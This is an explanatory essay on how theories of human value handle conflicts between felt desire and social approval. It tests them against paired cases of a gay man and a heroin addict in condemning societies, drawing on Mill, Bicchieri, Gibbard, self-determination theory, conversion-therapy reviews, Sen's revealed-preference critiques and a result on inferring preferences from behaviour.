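# How theories of human values handle conflicts between felt desire and social approval

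## The conflict between desire and social approval, and how to test a theory of it

Theories of value are attempts to explain what makes something worth wanting, having or doing. Most of the many theories built by philosophers, economists and psychologists give a large place either to what people want or to what the people around them approve of. Desire and approval often coincide, as with friendship, which nearly everyone wants and nearly every society praises. But a person may also feel drawn to something that his society condemns, or feel nothing for something that it praises. In these cases, it matters a great deal whether a theory counts the person's feelings, society's judgment or neither as evidence about what is good.

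Two imagined cases illustrate the difficulty. A gay man lives in a society that condemns homosexuality, and a heroin addict lives in a society that condemns heroin. Each man feels a strong desire, faces disapproval, and wishes the desire gone. Many people nonetheless believe that a good theory should distinguish the two cases. They think the addict would be better off without his desire, while the gay man would be better off without the condemnation. The cases are a useful test because they seem so different, yet the most obvious descriptions of them are the same. Comparing them does not imply that homosexuality is like addiction.

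The pair comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about reasoning and ethics. The discussion began with John Wentworth's post *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025). *Human Values ≠ Goodness* argues that a person's values are roughly whatever they yearn for when they imagine it, and that goodness is roughly whatever people tell one another to value. The gay man was Wentworth's own example. Wentworth wrote that such a man has little control over his attraction to men, and that condemnation usually fails to remove it. More often, the attraction starts to bring shame or anxiety, or the man hides it and feels alone.

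A commenter answered with the addict. Suppose that addiction has made heroin by far the most attractive thing the man can imagine, so that nothing he used to enjoy can compete. On Wentworth's definitions, getting more heroin is then one of the man's values and no part of his culture's goodness. The gay man's attraction lands in exactly the same place. The commenter thought this wrong, and challenged Wentworth to state, within his own framework, what the relevant difference between the two men is. Any framework that cannot do so, the commenter claimed, avoids a hard part of describing what values and goodness are. (The commenter also sketched an answer, which turns on what each man wants to want.)

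The commenter anticipated the suspicion that the supposed difference between the two cases only reflected personal sympathy for gay people, and so invited readers to replace the gay man with someone whose sexual fetish the commenter disapproves of and thinks society should stigmatize. The commenter held that the distinction would still apply, but allowed that a theorist could assert that the cases do not differ. The disagreement would then be about the two men rather than about whether the theorist has misused the words "values" and "goodness".

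The men differ in several ways. The drug itself produced the addict's craving, it damages his health, and it has crowded out his other interests. Listing these differences does not meet the challenge, because people also acquire a taste for coffee by drinking it, mountaineers damage their health, and falling in love crowds out other interests, at least for a while. A theorist has to pick out which fact about the addict bears on value and explain why, in a way that also gives believable results for coffee drinkers, mountaineers and lovers.

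### Six terms

Much of the argument in the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* was about the word "values". One commenter said that "What do you value?" is roughly a question about what a person finds desirable, whereas "What are your values?" is a question about ethical principles. For example, helping sick friends was one of the commenter's considered and endorsed values, but the thought of buying a friend's groceries and driving them over produced no yearning, only mild annoyance. This is the reverse of the paired cases, because approval is present and desire is missing. Using one word for both the craving for heroin and the resolve to help a friend hides the conflict between desire and approval, so it helps to have separate words.

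| Term | Meaning | In the paired cases |
|---|---|---|
| Felt desire | Attraction or yearning that a person experiences towards something, whether or not he acts on it | Both men have one, and it is strong |
| Revealed preference | A ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses | A gay man who never acts on his attraction reveals a preference for abstaining; an addict who buys heroin every day reveals a preference for heroin |
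| Social norm | A rule that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to | Each society has one against what the man desires |
| Well-being | What is good for a person | Whether each man's life would go better if he got what he desires, or if the desire went away |
| Moral goodness | What makes an act, a motive or a person right or admirable, as distinct from advantageous | Whether either man does wrong by acting on his desire |
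| Reason for action | A consideration that counts in favour of doing something | The addict's withdrawal pains count in favour of a dose tonight; his health counts against it |

Well-being and moral goodness are different things, so fulfilling a desire may be good for someone and still be wrong. A man who burns his aunt's will and inherits her house may live better for it, but he has still done wrong. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger does something admirable that leaves her somewhat worse off. A theory of well-being on which the house benefits the nephew does not excuse what he did to get it. Theorists who seem to contradict each other about the addict may be answering different questions. One may hold that a dose does him some good tonight by relieving him, another that he breaks a promise to his family by taking it. Both could be right without having settled what he has most reason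 to do.

Social disapproval tends to blur this distinction. The LessWrong curator who featured Wentworth's post guessed that everyday ideas of goodness mix rules for being a good member of society with prudent advice, such as to exercise and save money. Neighbours who condemn the addict often mean both that he does wrong and that he is ruining himself. People who condemn the gay man may mean both too, but evidence that he lives happily would rebut only the claim that he is ruining himself.

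The table's definition of moral goodness is deliberately minimal. Moral realists hold that some things are good whatever anyone feels about them. Anti-realists deny this, and another commenter listed several things they might mean by "good", including their own most fundamental preferences, widely shared preferences, preferences that are socially acceptable to promote, and preferences they want others to adopt. Choosing one of these meanings would decide the paired cases before anyone had argued about them. For instance, if "good" means what is socially acceptable to promote, the gay man's society is right about him by definition.

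### From "desired" to "worth desiring"

The best-known attempt to derive value from desire is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill wanted to show that happiness is desirable as an end, but he thought that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense. He argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Since each person desires his own happiness, Mill concluded that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.

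The problem with Mill's argument is that the ending "-able" has two meanings. "Visible" means "can be seen". If "desirable" meant only "can be desired", the fact that people desire a thing would prove it desirable. But Mill needed the word to mean "worth desiring", and G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that actual desire does not establish that. An addict's desire for heroin shows that a person can desire it, but not that it is worth desiring.

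Mill's defenders reply that he was writing about evidence, not the meaning of a word. Sight is evidence of what is visible even though eyes sometimes deceive, and desire might be fallible evidence of worth in the same way. A supposed good that nobody would ever want under any conditions has little to recommend it. This more modest reading is much harder to dismiss, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. If the addict's craving is some evidence that heroin is worth having, a theorist has to name what outweighs it, and then check that the same thing does not also outweigh the gay man's attraction. The wish to be rid of the desire is not enough, since both men have that wish. Wentworth faced the general problem when he answered critics of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He wrote that at some point one has to figure out "what counts as evidence about value", and he was very reluctant to let social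 messages settle what a person ought to want.

Mill's final step is a separate inference, from what is good for each person to what is good for everyone together. Even if the gay man's happiness is good for him, Mill needs further argument to show that the man's neighbours ought to promote it, or at least stop obstructing it.

It is as easy to infer "this deserves disapproval" from "people disapprove of this" as it is to infer "worth desiring" from "desired", and the inference is no better. A theorist who corrects Mill by replacing the individual's desire with society's verdict still has to show that the verdict is justified.

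### Five questions for a theory

A theory of desire and approval can go wrong in at least five ways, and a theory that does well on some of the following questions may do badly on others.

*Does the theory have room for the conflict at all?* Some views define values in a way that rules it out. One commenter on Wentworth's post held that people already follow their values and always will, because their values are the reason they do anything. Another called this clever but misleading, since what people do is a compromise between what society wants of them and what they would otherwise do. The reply was that someone who refuses to step out of a tenth-floor window to reach a free cake is still following his values, because he has considered the fall. By that reasoning, a gay man who marries a woman to escape scandal is also doing what he values, and disapproval is another consequence he takes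 into account. The view is consistent. But if a theorist goes further and lets conduct alone settle what a person values, then a man who is content in such a marriage and a man who is lonely in one for forty years have the same values as long as they behave alike, and the theory no longer recognizes the conflict it was supposed to explain.

*Can the theory separate the paired cases, or justify treating them alike?* An older LessWrong post, Alicorn's *wanting to want*, contains nearly the same pair. Mimi wants heroin and wants not to want it. Larry is a closeted gay man who was brought up to believe that homosexuality is gross and wrong, and he desperately wants to be rid of his attraction. Both have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Alicorn considers the common idea that a person's truest self lies in the desires they endorse at this second level. This seems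 right for Mimi, but it implies that Larry's hatred of his attraction belongs to his true self, when most people would sooner call the hatred the foreign part. A theorist who applies the rule to both cases without justifying the equal treatment fails the test.

A theory can treat the two cases alike without failing, provided it gives an argument for doing so. A reader of Alicorn's post imagined a "Heroin 2.0" without the health problems and the loss of motivation, and guessed that Mimi would be much less bothered by wanting it. Someone could build on this to claim that the desire for heroin is no worse than any other desire, and that the apparent difference comes entirely from the drug's side effects. That claim may be false, but it at least tries to explain why the cases look different.

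The same reader had proposed a way to tell Mimi from Larry, but it seems to depend on the judge's own moral views. On this account, Mimi wants to be rid of her desire because it obstructs her other goals, while Larry, underneath, only wants to do the right thing and mistakenly believes that homosexuality is wrong, so correcting the belief would end his conflict. Later in the thread, the reader explained that calling Larry mistaken rests on the premise that sex and romance between willing partners are good, except where they seriously interfere with something else that matters a great deal. A member of Larry's church would start from a different premise, apply the same analysis and conclude that Larry has his priorities in order. Another participant in the discussion of *wanting to want* admitted to being bothered by this, and could find no way to distinguish the two kinds of wish except by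 relying on one's own moral system.

The fetish swap in the original challenge checks for this fault. It keeps the structure of the case but replaces the desire with one that the judge dislikes. If the verdict changes, it probably depended on the judge's taste. A theorist may still legitimately put a moral premise into the theory, openly, and defend it, but the theory's verdicts then depend mainly on that defence and little on its account of desires and second-order desires.

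*Could the norm itself have produced the standard?* Consent is a natural standard for judging a change in someone's desires. The philosophy paper *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* examines a version of it for conditioning, which is training that attaches feelings to things by repetition. Under this proposal, a conditioned desire is alien, meaning not truly the person's own, if and only if the conditioning happens without his knowledge and consent. That fits Jack, who is conditioned against his will and acquires an alien desire, and Hansel, who agrees to the procedure and whose new desire seems authentic. The proposal fails when the wish to undergo the treatment was itself alien. This may be true of a gay man who asks a doctor to remove his attraction because his upbringing taught him to loathe it. He really does consent, but the norm he was raised with produced that consent. Medical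 standards are open to the same doubt. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a theorist who discounted the desires that psychiatry classed as symptoms would have been relying on a list that social condemnation had helped to shape.

But a social source cannot be enough to disqualify a standard. The addict may also have learned from parents and teachers that addiction is shameful, and most people do not think this makes his wish to stop any less his own. A theorist who rejects every wish with a social history will reject the addict's wish as well as the gay man's.

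*What follows from the theory about desires to harm others?* Another critic of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* described a sadist who greatly enjoys torturing animals and whose parents and society have taught him that this is wrong. If his values are what he yearns for, and he should follow social rules only as far as they serve those values in the long run, it seems to follow that he should obey when obedience lets him torture more animals later. A theorist can also make the opposite mistake of insisting that the sadist gets nothing out of torture because torture is wrong, which again confuses well-being with morality. Comparing the gay man with the addict doesn't test for these errors, because neither harms anyone simply by having his desire. A theory could distinguish the two perfectly and still give the wrong answer about the sadist. Social approval isn't a safe guide either. A different commenter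 pointed out that people in most places and times thought wars of conquest glorious, and that slavery was common through much of history.

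## How social norms become felt desires

A child gives up her seat on a bus because her mother is watching. Thirty years later, she cannot sit comfortably while an old man stands, even when nobody is watching. The social norm has become an internalized norm, which motivates her without outside pressure. How far this process can go matters in the cases of the gay man and the heroin addict. If norms can only add pressure to desires that people already have, felt desire and social approval remain separate sources of evidence about value. But a strong desire may itself reflect society's judgment if norms can also create desires.

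### Rules that depend on other people

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how a norm moves someone who has not internalized it. She defines norms in terms of preferences and expectations. A preference, for Bicchieri, is a disposition to choose, and it can differ from what a person likes. Someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense, because she picks it. Many preferences are also conditional on other people. A mother may beat her child only because the parents around her beat theirs and would look down on her if she did not, and she may dislike doing it.

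Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do and can be mistaken. She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold both expectations about most of their reference network, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them for that choice. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is not a social norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Wearing very high heels because fashionable women wear them does depend on what others do, but it is not a social norm either, because nobody reprimands a woman for wearing flat shoes.

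In *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how a norm changes what someone prefers. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff will always defect, because defecting gets her 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. So she cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate, and defects if she expects him to defect.

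A norm follower can have this ranking without feeling any warmth towards the other player. Bicchieri contrasts the norm follower, who may well prefer cheating to being cheated, with a benevolent person, who would rather be cheated. A norm can therefore change a person's revealed preferences without changing her felt desires.

A norm can survive even when most of the people who follow it dislike it. Bicchieri's example is a community where many women find the veil unpleasant but do not know that others feel the same. Each woman sees the others wearing it, assumes they are devout, infers that they expect her to wear it too, and puts it on, which gives the others the same false impression of her. Closeted gay men who marry women could sustain the norm against homosexuality in the same way, because each marriage makes it seem more likely that everyone else approves of the norm.

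To test whether someone follows a rule conditionally, Bicchieri asks what he would do if his expectations changed. A man who tells the truth out of habit may never have thought about why. If he discovered that everyone around him lied and concluded that honesty had become foolish, his preference for honesty would turn out to have been conditional. If the gay man moves to a tolerant city and still feels ashamed, the test doesn't settle whether he has internalized the norm, because his reference network may still be the relatives he left behind. Bicchieri describes a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years when he killed his "dishonored" daughter, and who cared only about the honour code of relatives and friends in his home village. The gay man's shame would be better evidence of internalization if it persisted after his family accepted him.

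### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Bicchieri says that people often call a norm "internalized" when it has given rise to matching moral beliefs, which motivate people regardless of what others do and make them feel guilty when they deviate. She thinks the tendency to conform to a social norm rests on expectations, and that guilt and shame strengthen it but are never its sole or ultimate cause. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argue instead, in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, that people come to follow norms as ends in themselves. They attribute this motivation, and the urge to punish violators, to a psychological mechanism for acquiring norms. The disagreement is partly about classification, because Bicchieri would call a rule a moral norm for anyone who follows it regardless of expectations. But both sides have to explain why people keep following a rule when they have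 no present reason to fear how others will react.

A rule can strongly influence someone who does not believe in it. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. People accept norms in discussion, real or imagined, by taking positions and exposing themselves to demands for consistency. They can be in the grip of a norm without doing any of this. Jonathan Birch, in an abstract for the conference *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), notes that Gibbard attributed this state to dogs as well as to people. Gibbard called what the two states have in common internalizing a norm. The study notes *Reading Gibbard, Chap 4* (2010) give his example of conversational distance. People follow the local rule about how close to stand, but few could say what it is.

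Gibbard illustrated the distinction with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram (1963) ordered each subject to give a victim electric shocks, using a generator that the subject did not know was fake. In that first study, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest setting, 450 volts, although many sweated, trembled and stammered. Gibbard thinks such a man accepts that he ought to stop, because the duty not to hurt people outweighs the duty to cooperate with an experimenter, but carries on because he is in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation.

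Milgram's results are consistent with this reading but do not establish it. A subject may tremble because he is acting against his judgment, or because he thinks he is doing something unpleasant but right. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who later reanalysed the obedience studies, argued that many subjects continued because they identified with the experiment's scientific purpose. On that account, these subjects accepted the norm they followed, at least while in the laboratory.

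The distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip is useful even if Milgram's subjects are a doubtful example of it. A gay man may conclude, after much thought, that nothing is wrong with loving men, and still flinch when a colleague asks about his weekend. He no longer accepts the norm but is still in its grip. Birch suggests that this grip has several levels, from bare motivational tendencies to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action.

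In their self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan divide internalization into stages according to how fully people experience a rule as their own. Under external regulation, people act to get a reward or avoid a punishment. Under introjection, they enforce the rule on themselves, feeling guilt or shame when they break it and pride when they keep it, but the rule still feels like pressure. With identification, they see a point in the rule and endorse it. With integration, they have also brought it into line with their other values and needs. People need not pass through every stage in order, and many rules never get beyond introjection.

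Deci and colleagues tested part of this account in *Facilitating Internalization* (1994). They gave students the dull task of watching for lights on a computer screen, and varied how many of three supports each student received: a reason for doing the task, an admission that it might be boring, and language that stressed choice rather than pressure. Later they left the students free to continue or do something else. Students who had received more supports continued for longer, and those who continued tended to say that they felt free and found the task worthwhile. When most of the supports were missing, persistence was not associated with these feelings, as one would expect from introjection. A short, harmless laboratory task is very different from a lifetime of condemnation, but the experiment suggests that people can follow the same rule equally faithfully while feeling quite differently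 about it.

Self-determination theory also gives a reason to expect the gay man and the addict to differ. Deci and Ryan hold that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships, and that nobody can fully integrate a rule that frustrates these needs. A rule against heroin may help the addict meet all three needs, but a rule against loving men cuts the gay man off from the kind of relationship he is most likely to want, so he may enforce it on himself for decades without making it his own. This prediction depends on the claim about needs, which is a substantive claim about human nature and would need its own defence.

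Even integration does not amount to a felt desire. Deci and Ryan class integrated motivation as extrinsic because the person acts for the sake of something he values and need not find the activity itself attractive. The commenter who endorsed helping sick friends but felt no yearning to do it could have fully integrated that norm.

### The girl and her clothes

People sometimes come to yearn for what their group admires. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and artificial intelligence, raised this possibility in reply to *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He distinguished between norms that a person has internalized, norms that she has not, and desires that she holds independently of norms or in spite of them. He illustrated each in turn with a twelve-year-old girl. She has picked up from older teenagers and celebrities she admires the view that a crop top with giant sweatpants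 looks wonderful. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. At night she arranges her pillows in a way that she finds cosy and has never mentioned to anyone.

Byrnes's complaint was that Wentworth had contrasted the parents' lesson with the pillows and left out the clothes. The girl is sincerely enthusiastic about her outfit and would be insulted to hear that she was only copying other people. (Wentworth answered that the style is one of her values if it excites her in its own right, and not if she mainly yearns for people to like her.)

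The girl's desire for the clothes is sincere, but it may still depend on what she expects other people to do. Like the woman in high heels, she may lose interest within weeks if the teenagers she admires start wearing something else. Bicchieri's conditional preferences and Byrnes's internalized norms can therefore overlap, although neither label suggests it.

Social learning might produce a feeling like hers in several ways, the simplest of which is conditioning. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this starts the transmission of norms. If admiration follows often enough when the girl dresses a certain way, the clothes themselves may come to feel good, as the bell may to Pavlov's dog.

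Another commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* pointed out that people can also redirect someone's behaviour by changing what that person believes, without creating a new desire. A preacher who promises a man many beautiful lovers in the afterlife gives him a new belief about how to satisfy a desire he already has. Similarly, a gay man whose church persuades him that sex with men leads to hell may avoid men for the rest of his life out of an ordinary fear of suffering, with his attraction unchanged.

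Byrnes's own explanation is a hypothesis he calls "Approval Reward". He set out its implications in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a 2025 post mainly about whether advanced artificial intelligence will resemble people. Byrnes thinks the brain has a built-in reward system that makes some experiences, such as eating, feel good and others, such as pain, feel bad. He proposes that one part of this system responds to other people's feelings about oneself, most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. For example, if a woman called Zoe is pleased with what I am doing, I feel good, and if she is displeased, I feel bad.

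In the next step of the hypothesis, I internalize the norm as my response generalizes from Zoe's actual reaction to an imagined one. I then feel some pride in doing what she would admire, even if she will never find out. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day in most people. For example, he thinks that someone saving for a car usually enjoys this seemingly unpleasant task already, though the benefit is three months away, because the saver is proud of the plan and tells friends about it, or at least imagines telling them.

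Byrnes also claims, more boldly, that the wishes people endorse, such as a second-order desire not to want sweets, come mostly from Approval Reward. He thinks urges, such as the craving for sweets itself, come mostly from the rest of the reward system. Roughly, people want to have the desires that would impress their friends and idols.

If Byrnes is right, his hypothesis would explain why the gay man and the addict both wish to be rid of their desires. Each grew up among people who would think better of him without the desire, so each would experience the wish as his own and the desire as an intrusion. Because the hypothesis predicts the same inner conflict in both men, we cannot use it alone to decide which of them is right to want to change. It also leaves open whether a wish loses authority because it came from a desire for approval.

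The evidence for Approval Reward is still thin. Byrnes bases it on groups of brain cells he calls hypothetical, and he says nobody has worked out all the details of how it operates in people. His everyday examples also have other explanations. The saver may simply be looking forward to the car. A good test would have to separate the pleasure of imagined approval from the pleasure of the goal, perhaps by checking whether people who are indifferent to approval have fewer second-order desires or only different ones.

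### How far approval can change attraction

Asking people what they find attractive is a poor way to discover whether social pressure has changed their feelings, because they may just give the acceptable answer. Jamil Zaki, Jessica Schirmer and Jason Mitchell tried to get around this problem in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (2011). Participants rated photographs of faces for attractiveness and then saw ratings supposedly given by their peers, which the researchers had made up so that some were higher than the participant's own and some were lower. They later rated the faces again while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

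Participants' second ratings moved towards those of the supposed peers. Faces that peers had apparently liked more also produced a stronger response than those they had apparently liked less in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that respond to rewards such as money. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell took this as a sign that participants had privately come to value the faces differently and were not just giving the answers they thought acceptable.

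The study had fewer than twenty participants, and its interpretation of the scans is open to question. The same brain regions might respond to the pleasure of agreeing with other people, in which case the face need not have become more attractive. The change may also be brief. Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu ran a similar experiment without a scanner and asked people to rate the faces again after different intervals. In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (2014), they reported an effect after one day and after three, but none after a week. Three days is too long for the effect to be politeness in the moment, but a single exposure to strangers' ratings seems to have no lasting effect. Years of messages from family and friends might do more, but these experiments did not test that.

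Attempts to change sexual orientation come much closer to the gay man's situation. Practitioners have used prayer, counselling and, mostly in earlier decades, electric shocks or nausea-inducing drugs paired with erotic pictures. Many participants badly wanted to change. An American Psychological Association task force (2009) reviewed 83 studies from 1960 to 2007 and concluded that lasting change was uncommon. Participants continued to report same-sex attraction. Some showed less physical arousal afterwards, but to all sexual material, and there was no good evidence that attraction to the other sex increased. Some learned to ignore their attractions or stop acting on them.

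Later reviewers reached similar conclusions. In *A Systematic Review of the Efficacy, Harmful Effects, and Ethical Issues Related to Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2021), Amy Przeworski, Emily Peterson and Alexandra Piedra judged that the studies reporting success had serious methodological flaws. In *Conversion Therapy* (2021), an assessment for the British government, Adam Jowett and colleagues reviewed 46 studies published since 2000. They found no robust evidence that such efforts change sexual orientation, but did find an association with poor mental health, including suicidal thoughts.

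The quality of the research limits what these reviews can establish. Very few studies assigned people to treatment at random. Many recruited volunteers through religious groups and relied on their own accounts, and a man who has stopped calling himself gay may still be attracted to men. Some people's attractions also shift over the years without any treatment, so researchers cannot attribute a change to the therapy without a comparison group. The findings about harm are also uncertain, because people who were already more distressed, or whose families were more hostile, may have been more likely to undergo treatment. The reviews therefore cannot rule out that some people's orientation changed during treatment. But if sustained pressure reliably redirected attraction, some of the many attempts on willing participants should have produced better evidence.

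These results are compatible with the experiments on faces. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell found small shifts in people's ratings of how attractive particular faces were, which is very different from a reversal in which sex someone is attracted to. Social approval might influence which men a gay man finds handsome, and how much he likes a beard or a certain haircut, without being able to stop him desiring men. Wentworth cited no studies when he wrote that condemnation usually fails to remove such an attraction, but the reviews support his claim.

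The addict's desire also survives condemnation. Psychiatrists count continued drug use despite the social problems it causes as a sign of addiction. So a theorist who calls the gay man's desire genuine because disapproval has failed to remove it would have to say the same of the addict's craving for heroin.

### Felt and social at once

A critic in the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* argued that the contrast between felt values and social values is confused, because "felt" describes how a mind represents a value and "social" describes where the value came from. A mind may represent a value as a bodily sensation, a vague feeling or a belief that the person can put into words. Values can also come from the body's own regulation, incentives and philosophical reflection. The critic compared Wentworth's division to sorting computers into laptops and machines that run Unix, two categories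 that overlap because many laptops run Unix.

The two descriptions can combine in any way:

| | Felt as attraction or aversion | Held as an explicit judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from other people** | The girl's delight in her clothes; the gay man's shame | A rule of etiquette that someone can recite but does not care about |
| **From another source** | The addict's craving; the girl's pleasure in her pillows | A conclusion that someone reaches by working through an argument alone |

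The critic accepted that how people represent a value is correlated with where it came from, though not strongly. Wentworth's contrast is therefore a fair rule of thumb for someone who keeps telling himself that he ought to enjoy opera but never does. It helps much less with internalized norms. Another commenter mentioned communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Their yearning was clearly sincere, but few people would have it without having encountered the doctrine.

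The objection also changes the description of the gay man's conflict. If he has internalized the norm, he feels it as well as his attraction, so a theorist who trusts feelings will not automatically favour the attraction. A theorist might reply that shame is only an aversion, and that value lies in what people yearn for. That works for a man whose upbringing gave him nothing except shame. But another man may long to be the kind of husband and father his church admires, and imagine that life with real tenderness. Unlike his attraction to men, this longing came from other people, but he feels both and cannot tell from their strength which one to follow.

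## What choices and statements reveal about desire

Observers cannot feel the gay man's attraction or shame. They can only watch what he does and listen to what he says, and he has reasons to be careful about both. Economists have nonetheless tried to infer people's preferences from their choices, and survey researchers have looked for ways to get honest answers about things people conceal.

### Reading preferences off choices

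The economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference theory in 1938. He wanted to base economics on what economists can observe, which includes purchases but not feelings. If a shopper takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same price, the economist records that she prefers tea and need not ask whether she enjoys it. Like Bicchieri, the economist uses "prefers" to mean a disposition to choose.

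An economist can build a ranking from a person's choices only if those choices are consistent. One condition, contraction consistency, is that someone who picks an option from a menu must also pick it from any shorter version of that menu that still includes it. If a shopper picks tea from tea, coffee and juice, she must still pick tea when the juice runs out. A related condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks tea when coffee is available must never pick coffee when tea is available. Many economists have treated such conditions as part of choosing rationally.

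The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who breaks both conditions. At the end of dinner, one apple is left in the basket. The guest would like it, but she takes nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Write *x* for taking nothing, *y* for taking a particular apple and *z* for taking the other one. Her choices are then:

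- from {*x*, *y*}, she picks *x*;
- from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, she picks *y*.

Contraction consistency requires her to pick *y* from the shorter menu because she picks it from the longer one, but she does not. She also breaks the weak axiom, because she takes the apple when she could take nothing in one case, and takes nothing when she could take the apple in the other. Yet her choices make sense to anyone who knows the rule about last apples. Her appetite is the same in both cases, but the second apple lets her take *y* without breaking the rule.

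The same pattern looks much odder without a norm behind it. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that crème caramel is also available. He may still have a reason, perhaps that a kitchen attempting crème caramel is likely to make good brownies. The diner's choices have the same form as the guest's, so an economist who sees only the form has no grounds for calling one polite and the other confused. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

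Defenders of the consistency conditions reply that Sen has described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest never reverses a preference between the same two things. This description is sensible, but by adopting it they concede much of Sen's point. The economist has to know about the norm before he can tell which differences to include when describing the options. If he may include any difference he likes, the conditions no longer rule out any sequence of choices.

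In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that choices can mislead an economist about what is good for the chooser. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts to stop the torture of others because the thought of it makes him ill acts from sympathy, and success makes him feel better. Someone who feels no worse off, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, acts from commitment. He may do so even when he expects to end up worse off.

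Sen illustrated this with another story about apples. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large one. The first boy protests that this is unfair. Asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one, and his friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The friend assumes that the first boy's choice would show what he wanted. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he would have lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have given it up only to follow a rule about manners.

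A gay man who avoids relationships for his mother's sake may be happier alone because her distress would hurt him so much, or he may be miserable but believe that he owes it to her. In both cases, his choice reveals a preference for staying single. An economist can say that he preferred this, all things considered, which is true in the economist's sense of the word. But the economist can then no longer infer that he is better off for having done what he preferred.

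### Three parts of a public choice

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people who misrepresent what they want because of how others would react. He called this preference falsification. He divided the value a person gets from a public choice into three parts. The intrinsic part comes from the option itself, the reputational part from how other people respond, and the expressive part from being true to oneself.

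People with opposite felt desires can make the same choice. Suppose a gay man and a straight man live in a society that condemns homosexuality, and each can either live openly with a man or marry a woman. Both might marry a woman.

| | Gay man, living with a man | Gay man, marrying a woman | Straight man, living with a man | Straight man, marrying a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
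| Reputational | −7 | 3 | −7 | 3 |
| Expressive | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** | **−7** | **13** |

Both men marry women, and the parish register doesn't show that the straight man's choice wins by 20 points and the gay man's by only 1. Without the reputational row, the gay man would score 10 for living with a man and 1 for marrying a woman.

The table also suggests that an observer might learn more from a change in attitudes. If the society became a little more tolerant, so that the reputational loss from living with a man fell from 7 to 5, the gay man would change his choice and the straight man would not. But the observer would see this difference only if attitudes changed enough. In a society where the loss was 20, the gay man would marry even after a considerable improvement, and an observer might wrongly conclude that attitudes had not influenced his choice.

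An addict's purchases are just as hard to interpret. He may buy heroin because his craving outweighs intense shame, or because he feels a moderate craving and little shame.

### Why watching for longer does not help

An observer who watches someone in any number of different situations still cannot work out what that person wants without making further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

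They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, is whatever turns those wants into conduct, including the person's mistakes and biases. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what he would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and wants to find the reward function *R*, which represents the person's desires. Further watching could not teach him anything, but he still cannot find *R*. Any reward function can be paired with a planner, a rule for turning rewards into behavior, that produces π whatever the rewards are. So every set of desires is compatible with everything the person does.

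If an addict buys heroin every day, three different explanations fit all his purchases, past and future. He may want to buy heroin and be perfectly competent at doing what he wants. He may want nothing, and his planner, the process that turns desires into actions, produces the purchases anyway. Or he may want the opposite, and his planner reliably makes him do whatever he wants least.

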